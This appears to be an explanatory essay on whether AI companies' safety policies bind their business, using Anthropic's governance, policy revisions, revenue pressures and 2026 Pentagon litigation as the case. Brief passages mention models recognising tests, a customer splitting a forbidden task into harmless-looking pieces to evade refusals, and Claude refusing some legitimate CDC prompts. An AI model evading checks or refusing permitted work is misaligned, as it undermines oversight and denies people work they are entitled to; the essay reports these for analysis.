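# Safety policies as binding limits on a company's business, and how such limits are made to last

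## What AI safety policies promise and who can change them

An AI safety policy is any published rule that limits how a company builds, releases, sells or uses its AI. Large developers usually have more than one. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product. A frontier safety framework describes how the company plans to handle severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Companies write these policies themselves, so the people who set a limit are generally those whose revenue it reduces.

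Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, is the best-documented case. Former executives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 and presented it as a company focused on safety. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and the listing required it to publish its finances and voting structure.

### Four kinds of promise

Some promises limit how any customer may use the product. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, nobody may use Claude to design weapons, or to track a person's movements or communications without that person's consent. A team at the company watches for violations and can warn a customer, slow down the service or cut it off. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the technical safeguards deal adequately with the potential harm. The company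 therefore decides when to make exceptions to a prohibition that it labels universal.

Other promises limit who may buy, regardless of the buyer's intentions. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region from using its services, even if that company operates elsewhere. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that it did this because governments in those regions can compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

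A company can also attach conditions to training a model or releasing it. Training is the computing process in which a model learns from data, and pretraining is its first stage. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gave two main purposes for the delay: to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). The delay was a single decision, but in the same essay Amodei also adopted an experimental rule. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic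 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he wants the industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

Standing conditions like these normally belong in a frontier safety framework. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023.

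The RSP also contains a fourth kind of promise, procedural duties to test, document, publish or submit to review. For example, Anthropic has to issue Risk Reports on its models. The August 2026 *Risk Report* argued claim by claim that the expected harm from misaligned models is low, and listed ways the argument could fail, one being that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic's researchers believe. Such a document gives outsiders something to check, even with passages blacked out. But a company can fully meet a duty to report and still release the model, whereas a limit on uses or buyers requires it to turn down money as soon as someone offers it.

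### How a company is governed

Who can change these promises depends on how a company makes decisions. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive runs the business with the other managers. Stockholders do not give orders to managers directly, but if they dislike how the company is run, they can vote for other directors or sell their shares.

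The board must follow the company's charter, also called the certificate of incorporation. This founding document sets the company's purpose, share classes and voting rules, and a board decision that contradicts it is invalid. In Delaware, where Anthropic and many other large American companies are incorporated, changing the charter normally requires both a board resolution and a stockholder vote.

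A company can separate votes from money by issuing different classes of shares, each with its own rights. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes several classes. A Class A share, the kind the public can buy, has one vote. A Class N share has the same claim on the company's money but generally no vote, and its holders are mainly business partners. Two other classes have special voting rights but no claim on the money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board through Class T. Class F gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so people who buy shares on the exchange cannot outvote them, even if they all vote together.

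Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, which legally requires them to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. It does not require them to take every profitable contract. Courts rarely overrule a business decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal interest in it, so a board can usually defend adopting a costly safety rule to protect the company's reputation or long-term value, and can usually defend dropping the rule later. Anthropic's directors must weigh more than stockholders' financial interests because the company is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

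A safety policy ranks below all of this. Management or the board adopts it and can amend it without asking the stockholders, the customers or the people it is meant to protect, unless the charter or a contract provides otherwise.

### Rewriting a policy

Anthropic, for example, revises its usage policy every year in response to customer feedback and to what its models have become able to do, as its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains. It published the latest version on 8 October 2026, and the changes took effect on 12 November. Most of them clarified existing rules. A new section gathered the scattered prohibitions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and the company added controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own. The revision also loosened some rules. Political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, and journalism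 is no longer on the list of high-risk uses, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

Frontier safety frameworks change in the same way. Anthropic describes the RSP as a "voluntary framework" and issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. An October 2024 version lengthened the interval between tests of its models from three months to six, after Anthropic had missed the three-month deadline by three days. Anthropic argued that rushing makes the tests worse. The company also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it archives a goal once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" it. One archived goal was to build an internal method for finding holes in its safeguards that is at least as good as the combined efforts of the outside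 testers it pays. Anthropic met that goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

The company publishes these changes, often with the altered wording marked, so an attentive reader can see what changed, but publication gives readers no power to stop the changes.

There is a good case for making safety policies easy to amend. A company that wrote its framework in 2023 had to guess what models would be able to do in 2026, and some of its thresholds were bound to turn out vague, pointless or too weak. Freezing the text would have preserved those mistakes and made the policy as hard to tighten as to loosen. But the power to fix a rule also lets a company drop one that has started to hurt its business, and it can be difficult for outsiders to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or abandons a commitment.

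### Where the commercial pressure comes from

The more a safety rule costs a company, the more tempting it is to drop, and several groups can raise that cost, most obviously investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November 2026 listing, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97, which Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, put at 17% above the offer price. Investors who pay such prices expect growth. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would value the stock lower because of the company's public benefit status.

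When Amodei announced that training would be delayed for safety, Anthropic's shares opened roughly 7% higher, Nolan reported. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because it reflects only one morning's trading. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could also have raised the price.

Large customers have more direct influence. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), so a business that dislikes a restriction can do that instead of arguing for a change. Anthropic has been trying to move such customers to multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for a fixed minimum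 spend.

Governments are also customers, but they have powers that ordinary customers lack, and refusing one can lose a company private business too. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The two sides were still in court in the autumn. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection because of the dispute.

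Rivals may also sell what a cautious company withholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay Lotz quoted, Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in this race because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He granted that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argued that good practices can also spread, because they attract recruits and sometimes customers, and competitors then copy them. Mowshowitz (2026) was less hopeful in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He read the October prospectus as Anthropic telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI, and that most of the slowing down Amodei had called for would have to happen across the whole industry. A month later the company did slow down alone, though only by six weeks so far.

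Anthropic's computing costs put it under pressure to increase revenue even when nobody is making demands of it. The company rents most of its computing power under long contracts and owes much of the money regardless of customer demand. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its spending commitments had reached about $895.4 billion by the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Revenue in the three months to 30 September was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal some thirteen years of revenue. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", the company told investors in a passage that Kahn quoted. Growth had slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million had become an operating loss of $567 million. Price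 cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by some $600 million between the two quarters.

The same accounts show that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing brought in more. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for a donation programme, the quarter was profitable. The company could therefore afford to turn down a good deal of business for a while, but it could not stop growing for long.

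These groups overlap. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power. Alphabet is another large supplier, and its subsidiary Google sells competing models.

The share of revenue a company gives up to keep a promise can change quickly. When Anthropic shut out Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, and a loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars was a noticeable share of its business. A year later, quarterly revenue was twelve times as large. The same loss would be a small share of that, although nobody outside the company knows how much those customers would be spending by now.

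Amodei says that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be true. To judge such a claim by any AI company, it helps to ask whether its safety policy ever stops business that would have been profitable, and what happens to the policy when stopping that business becomes expensive.

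## Safety as a product feature and safety as a hard constraint

Two companies can publish the same safety policy and follow it for different reasons. One turns down certain business because doing so is profitable in the long run, while the other would turn it down even at a loss. They behave alike as long as the safe choice is also the profitable one, and differ only when a customer offers enough money for a forbidden use.

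### Two ways to maximise profit

A company of the first kind, a feature firm, chooses whichever of its possible actions it expects to be most profitable. Safety affects profit through demand, because customers may pay extra for a model that does not leak their data; through liability, because a court may make the company pay for harm; and through reputation, which affects who will work for the company, invest in it or buy from it later. Let A be the set of all actions open to the firm and π(a) the profit it expects from action a, including these effects. The feature firm picks the action in A with the highest π(a). It supplies safety as a laptop maker supplies battery life, up to the point where a little more would cost more than it brings in.

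A constrained firm uses the same expected profit function π but rules out the forbidden actions first. It then picks the action with the highest π(a) from P, the set of permitted actions. It can compete as hard as any other firm within P, but expected profit plays no part in deciding which actions belong to P. A firm that adds an action to P as soon as someone offers enough money for it is treating safety as a product feature.

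Suppose a customer offers a contract that would add $20 million to profit but requires a use that the policy forbids. Accepting would also damage trust in the company, so some other customers would leave and some staff would resign. If a firm that treats safety as a product feature estimates that loss at $15 million, it accepts, because the contract is still worth a net $5 million. If it estimates the loss at $25 million, it refuses, and may well present the refusal as a matter of principle. A firm that treats safety as a hard constraint refuses in both cases and does not need the estimate. If the customer raises the offer to $200 million, the first firm accepts under either estimate and the second still refuses.

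Economists usually define a constraint's shadow price as the extra profit a firm would earn if the limit were loosened by one small unit, such as an additional hour of factory time. A ban on a use can't be loosened by one small unit, so the nearest equivalent is the difference between the most profit the firm could make without the ban and the most it can make with it. For the $20 million contract, the difference is $5 million if the lost trust would cost the firm $15 million. If the lost trust would cost $25 million, the difference is zero, because the firm would have refused the contract even without the ban.

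Many real companies probably fall in between. Their managers dislike breaking the rule enough to give up a lot of money to avoid it, but not an unlimited amount. The table adds a firm whose managers mind breaking the rule as much as losing $100 million, on top of any lost trust.

| Offer | Lost trust | Feature firm | Firm with a $100 million penalty | Constrained firm | Shadow price of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
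| $20 million | $15 million | accepts | refuses | refuses | $5 million |
| $20 million | $25 million | refuses | refuses | refuses | zero |
| $200 million | $15 million | accepts | accepts | refuses | $185 million |
| $200 million | $25 million | accepts | accepts | refuses | $175 million |

At $20 million, the firm with the penalty refuses, just as the constrained firm does. It accepts once the offer exceeds the penalty and the lost trust combined, at $115 million or $125 million. This matters for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because a reluctance strong enough to rule out every realistic offer in 2025 may be too weak to rule out the larger offers of 2027. The lost trust may grow too, since a larger company has more customers to lose and a larger contract attracts more attention. If it grows as fast as the offers do, the feature firm will keep refusing.

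### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a safety policy binding may mean that it is active, legally enforceable, or durable. An active policy changes what the company does, so its shadow price is above zero. A legally enforceable policy is one that someone outside management can ask a court or regulator to enforce. A policy is durable if revoking it carries a penalty or requires the consent of people who do not gain from revoking it. A promise can have any one of these properties without the other two.

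Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research is probably an active constraint, because it delays work that the company would otherwise start at once. It probably has no force beyond that, since outsiders have no contract to sue on and the company would lose little by ending the experiment.

A promise can be legally enforceable without lasting long or changing what a company does. For example, a software company might give a hospital a one-month trial and agree in the contract not to train models on the patients' records. The hospital could sue if the company broke the promise during the trial, but the company has no use for the records, and the promise lapses when the trial ends.

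A pledge can also be durable without being binding. For example, the founder of a translation company might pledge in speeches and job advertisements never to build autonomous weapons, and half the engineers might join because of it. The company would then lose those engineers if it dropped the pledge. But if nobody has ever asked the company for weapons, the pledge has not limited its business, and a line in a speech rarely gives anyone grounds to sue.

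A hard constraint describes how a company makes decisions, so it is not necessarily enforceable or durable. A chief executive may sincerely treat a limit as absolute, but a successor may abolish it a week after taking over.

### Side constraints and excluded reasons

Long before AI companies existed, philosophers distinguished giving a consideration heavy weight from refusing to trade it off at all. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick separated rights as goals from rights as side constraints. If respect for rights is a goal, a person should minimize violations overall, which may require committing one to prevent several, whereas side constraints forbid the person from committing any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a fourth, innocent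 person. On Nozick's view, killing the fourth person would be wrong, even to prevent more deaths.

A firm that declines to build a surveillance system may know that a less careful rival will build a worse one. If the firm's aim is to minimise harmful surveillance, it has a reason to take the contract. If it treats not building such systems as a side constraint, it will decline whatever the rival plans to do. A company that breaks its own limit to keep a worse company from winning has therefore treated the limit as a goal, though it may not have put profit first.

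Nozick left open whether his constraints give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and according to the encyclopedia entry, he never explained why rights should otherwise always win. A chapter on his theory, *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), criticises him for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The same criticism applies to companies. An argument that a danger deserves great weight supports a large penalty, but showing that no offer, however large, should outweigh the danger requires a further argument.

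Nozick also discussed a weaker kind of protection, which lawyers call a liability rule. It lets others cross a person's boundary without consent as long as they pay compensation, whereas a property rule requires consent. A feature firm treats its safety limits rather like a liability rule, in that it considers itself free to cross them if it accepts a loss of trust. But that loss does not compensate the people the firm has harmed.

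The legal philosopher Joseph Raz focused on how people reason rather than on which acts they rule out. Heuer (2023) explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz understood many obligations as an ordinary reason to do something combined with an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to let certain other considerations guide the decision. She gives the example of a parent who promises to choose a school based only on the child's interests. The best school is far away and expensive. The fees and the long commute are still real drawbacks, and the parent has every reason to wish they were lower, but must not base the choice on them.

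Raz's account fits a company's hard constraint better than Nozick's in one respect, because it rules out revenue as a reason for breaking the rule but allows other reasons. In another of Heuer's examples, someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch may break the promise to help an elderly relative in urgent need, but not because a neighbour's brunch sounds more fun. Likewise, a company could lift a prohibition because new safeguards have removed the danger, without letting revenue influence the decision. When Anthropic agrees to different restrictions with a government customer, it would pass this test if it based the decision on the quality of the safeguards rather than the size of the contract.

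Heuer adds that the exclusion applies only to reasons for breaking a commitment. Someone who keeps a promise to meet for lunch may also look forward to the lunch. Similarly, a company may profit from keeping its safety policy, and even advertise it, without turning the constraint into a feature. The company's motives matter only when it could profit by breaking the policy.

### Whether a firm should give up profit at all

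Economists disagree about whether managers should accept constraints that cost money. Milton Friedman (1970) gave the best-known argument against doing so in *A Friedman doctrine*. Executives work for the stockholders, so an executive who sacrifices profit for a social purpose spends other people's money. In effect he imposes a tax and decides how to spend it, though nobody elected him to do either. He may also spend it badly, because running a company does not make him an expert on inflation or poverty. Stockholders can dismiss him for it, and customers can leave for less scrupulous firms. Friedman suspected that much of the talk of social responsibility was a "cloak" for self-interest. For instance, a large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they make it easier to recruit.

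Friedman's ideal company still obeys the law and what he called "ethical custom", and it competes without deception or fraud. He objected to managers who add further limits at the owners' expense. He did not object to sole proprietors who do so with their own money, and he accepted that people may found a corporation for some purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Anthropic similarly told investors, on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it must "balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public benefit. The charge that managers are taxing unwilling owners is much weaker against a company that announced this before selling its shares. However, a duty to balance is not a hard constraint, because a large enough gain on one side can outweigh a harm on the other.

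Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, disputed Friedman's picture of stockholders. They argued that stockholders care about more than money, just as people who pay extra for free-range chicken do. On Friedman's view, the company should earn as much as it can and leave its owners to spend the proceeds on good causes. Hart and Zingales agreed that this works for charity, but argued that it fails when the company creates profit and damage together and individuals can't undo the damage. In their example, Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Stockholders who dislike the killings may achieve less by donating their share of the profit to gun control than by having Walmart stop selling the magazines. The same is true of a dangerous AI model whose weights have leaked, since stockholders can't use their dividends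 to recover the weights.

Their model compares a clean action, which does no damage, with a dirty one, which earns more and causes damage d. A stockholder who feels responsible for the choice puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage, and votes for the clean action if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd.

Suppose the same contract, with $15 million of lost trust, involves a forbidden use that would do $40 million of damage to outsiders. Refusing earns nothing and accepting earns $5 million, so the stockholder votes to refuse if λ is greater than 5/40, or one-eighth. If the offer rises to $200 million, accepting earns $185 million, and even a stockholder with a λ of 1, who minds a dollar of outsiders' losses as much as a dollar of lost profit, votes to accept. The socially minded stockholder therefore resembles the firm with a finite penalty, with λd in place of the $100 million, and has no hard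 constraint despite rejecting Friedman's view.

Hart and Zingales proposed that stockholders vote on such questions. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits*, a summary of their work, points out that a vote also addresses Friedman's worry about managers who pursue their own causes, because stockholders who care only about profit can reject the proposal. At Anthropic, where the co-founders can outvote everyone else, such a vote would mainly show what the founders think.

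*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Benabou and Tirole, 2010) distinguishes three kinds of corporate social responsibility. A company may take a longer view of its own profit, it may do good on behalf of stakeholders who want it to, or its insiders may give its money away on their own initiative. Friedman's objection applies mainly to the insiders' philanthropy. A competent company that treats safety as a product feature already takes the longer view of profit. Acting on behalf of stakeholders may cost the company nothing either, provided that they accept higher prices, lower wages or lower returns.

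### The case for selling safety

If customers will pay for safety, a company can provide it without sacrificing profit, so its directors have nothing to justify to stockholders and Friedman would have no objection. The policy is also more likely to survive a change of management. Even a new chief executive who cares only about money will keep a safeguard that is profitable, whereas a constraint that rests on the founders' convictions may end when they leave.

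Safety practices that attract customers can also spread to other companies. The "race to the top" argument starts from Amodei's point that competitors copy good practices. Once rivals have caught up, the first developer needs a further improvement to stand out, so the standard keeps rising. A company that gives up business on principle does not start this process, because a rival can take the customer.

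The race to the top works only if buyers can tell a safer model from one with better publicity and care enough to switch. Rivals must also lose less by copying a safeguard than by going without it. If a safeguard makes the product slower or more irritating, the same competition can push companies to weaken it.

Recent reports suggest that business customers care a lot about convenience and price. When Anthropic released new models in September 2026, it promoted them as less likely to trigger the safeguards that send users to more restricted responses. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would meet 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. OpenAI took the opposite approach with its Astra model, warning that the safeguards might mistake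 legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Companies tend to advertise what they think customers want, and in Anthropic's case that was fewer interruptions. Customers may want this without wanting less safety, because a filter that stops blocking legitimate medical questions may protect the public just as well. The percentages do not show how many of the eliminated interventions were false alarms.

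Cost is a more obvious concern. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. One consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Customers this worried about cost are unlikely to pay much more for precautions whose effects they never see.

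Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's weak third quarter to unpopular models, data retention issues and an impressive competitor. He did not suggest that customers had come or left because of the company's stance on catastrophic risk. He also thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic did not expect investors to reward such sacrifices either.

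This evidence is indirect. Measuring what buyers would pay for safety alone would require two models with the same price and abilities but different safeguards, and customers who understood the difference.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers who pay for safety mostly pay for their own. A bank wants a model that does not leak its records or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen, because almost all the benefit would go to people outside the sale. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities, and markets alone usually provide too little protection against harmful ones.

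Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. This is to be expected, since a prospectus is meant to inform investors. But a firm that treats safety as a product feature makes its decisions on the same basis, and counts a harm only to the extent that it becomes a cost to the firm.

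Defenders of the feature view reply that the law can restore the financial incentive for safety. If victims can sue, expected damages reduce the company's profit, π, so it takes precautions even if it does not care about the victims. Insurance strengthens this incentive because the company pays premiums every year, not only after a disaster. An insurer can also require better safeguards as a condition of cover.

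This reply is persuasive for moderate-sized accidents that victims can trace to a particular product. It is much weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and its developer has $200 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only $2 billion. If the model would earn $5 billion, releasing it is profitable for the developer but a net loss for society as a whole.

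Insurers could close this gap only by covering the remaining $800 billion. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Liability also does little about harm that the law permits, such as government-authorised surveillance. So it is least reliable for some of the dangers that safety policies are supposed to address.

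### Telling the two apart from outside

Outsiders seldom learn what a customer offered, and they can only guess how much trust the company expected to lose by accepting. A company that turns down $20 million may be a constrained firm, a firm with a large penalty, or a feature firm that expected to lose $25 million. Its refusal shows only that it valued keeping the rule, for whatever reason, at least as much as what it gave up. An acceptance is more revealing. If a company knowingly sells a use that it had ruled out, and the danger has not changed, it was probably willing to give up the limit for enough money.

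Critics have judged Anthropic mostly on its rewriting of its pause promise in February 2026. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. A critical blog post was titled *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The rewriting is consistent with a company that treats safety as a product feature, but equally consistent with one that treats safety as a goal in Nozick's sense and has decided that pausing alone would not make anyone safer. It is evidence that the pause was not a hard constraint, but it does not show that the company's motive was money.

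Better evidence would come from cases in which the explanations predict different behaviour. A private refusal is more informative than a public one, since a company gains little reputation from turning down an offer that nobody hears about. Such refusals may come to light later through court records or former employees. Refusing one very large offer is also stronger evidence than refusing a hundred small ones. If an internal memo recommending an exception discussed revenue at length, the company was not excluding revenue in Raz's sense.

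Exceptions also help show whether a company treats safety as a hard constraint. A company that does will give a small customer and a large one the same answer when they ask for the same forbidden use with equally good safeguards. If a company relaxes a rule because it was badly designed, but only after the rule starts to cost money, and the flaw was just as visible before, the cost is the more likely reason for the change.

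Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 came closer than most cases to testing whether a company will keep a safety limit when doing so is expensive, but the refusal was so public that the company could also hope to gain trust from it.

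## Refusing customers and uses

A company that publishes a ban on some use of its AI has to apply that ban to whoever is typing the request. This takes several steps, and each can fail.

### How a use limit works

Suppose a debt collector wants Claude to work out from phone location data where certain people sleep and whom they visit. Anthropic's usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent, which covers this case fairly clearly. Other terms are harder to apply, and customers tend to read unclear rules in their own favour. For example, nobody has settled how many people a government must watch before it is conducting mass surveillance, or whether a weapon is fully autonomous if a person launches it but it picks its own target.

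The policy becomes an obligation when the debt collector signs a contract that includes it. Anthropic can then end the service if the collector breaks the rule, and perhaps sue. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so a company that sells through resellers needs each reseller to pass the restriction on to its own customers. A customer with enough bargaining power can also insist on removing the clause.

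Sellers also screen buyers. Screening suits limits that depend on the buyer's identity, since company registers often show who owns a firm. It reveals much less about intentions, because a debt collector that plans to follow people home will not disclose this when it signs up. A buyer that would fail the screening can also buy through a middleman.

Claude may refuse the request, because Anthropic trains it to turn down some harmful tasks. The collector can try to get around this by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces, such as asking for a program that finds where each phone spends the night and adding the names later. Refusals can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners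 to fix this, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Monitoring is meant to catch harmful use that the model does not refuse. Software scans activity on commercial Claude as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It will miss a harmful purpose that never appears in the text, and if Anthropic makes it more sensitive, it will interrupt more legitimate work.

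If the company controls the computers the model runs on, it can suspend a customer once it finds a violation, but by then the customer may have what it wanted. The company also loses more revenue by suspending a large account than a small one, which gives it a reason to accept a weak excuse from a large customer.

Finally, the seller may negotiate exceptions. For example, it might let a police force with a court order track a suspect, which any sensible policy would allow. But every exception gives the next customer a precedent to cite when asking for their own.

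### Deployments the seller cannot see

Most of these steps depend on the seller being able to observe the model in use, which it often can't do in secret government work. The American military gets Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic's role ends once it supplies the model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter a model after deployment or shut it off. Monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. To change how the model behaves, the company must train a replacement, which the military and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Lin called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit".

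Such a limit depends mostly on the customer's own lawyers and staff, and on any refusals Anthropic has trained into the model. If someone breaks the rule, Anthropic may hear about it from a contractor or a journalist, or not at all.

A company can damage its relationship with a customer just by asking how its product was used. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic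 would keep its software running, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a human decision. For two years the Pentagon did not treat these two red lines as a security problem, and one of its agencies gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

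In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

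Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in his emails to Michael. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Better models could remove that objection. He argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", a problem that a more reliable model would make worse. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

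Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, in the same week that Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause training. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Or he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since a company can hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

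Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even outside defence work.

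He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The only analysis supporting it was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged the designation under section 3252, a provision on military procurement, before Lin in San Francisco. It filed the other case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) sends challenges directly there.

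On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. If the Pentagon had real security concerns, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, together, the rulings excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but allowed it to keep working with other agencies.

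Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also held that the government had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and had misapplied section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. It argued instead that the company might secretly corrupt a future version, but offered no evidence of such a plan.

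Her rulings did not affect the FASCSA designation, so Michael maintained that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

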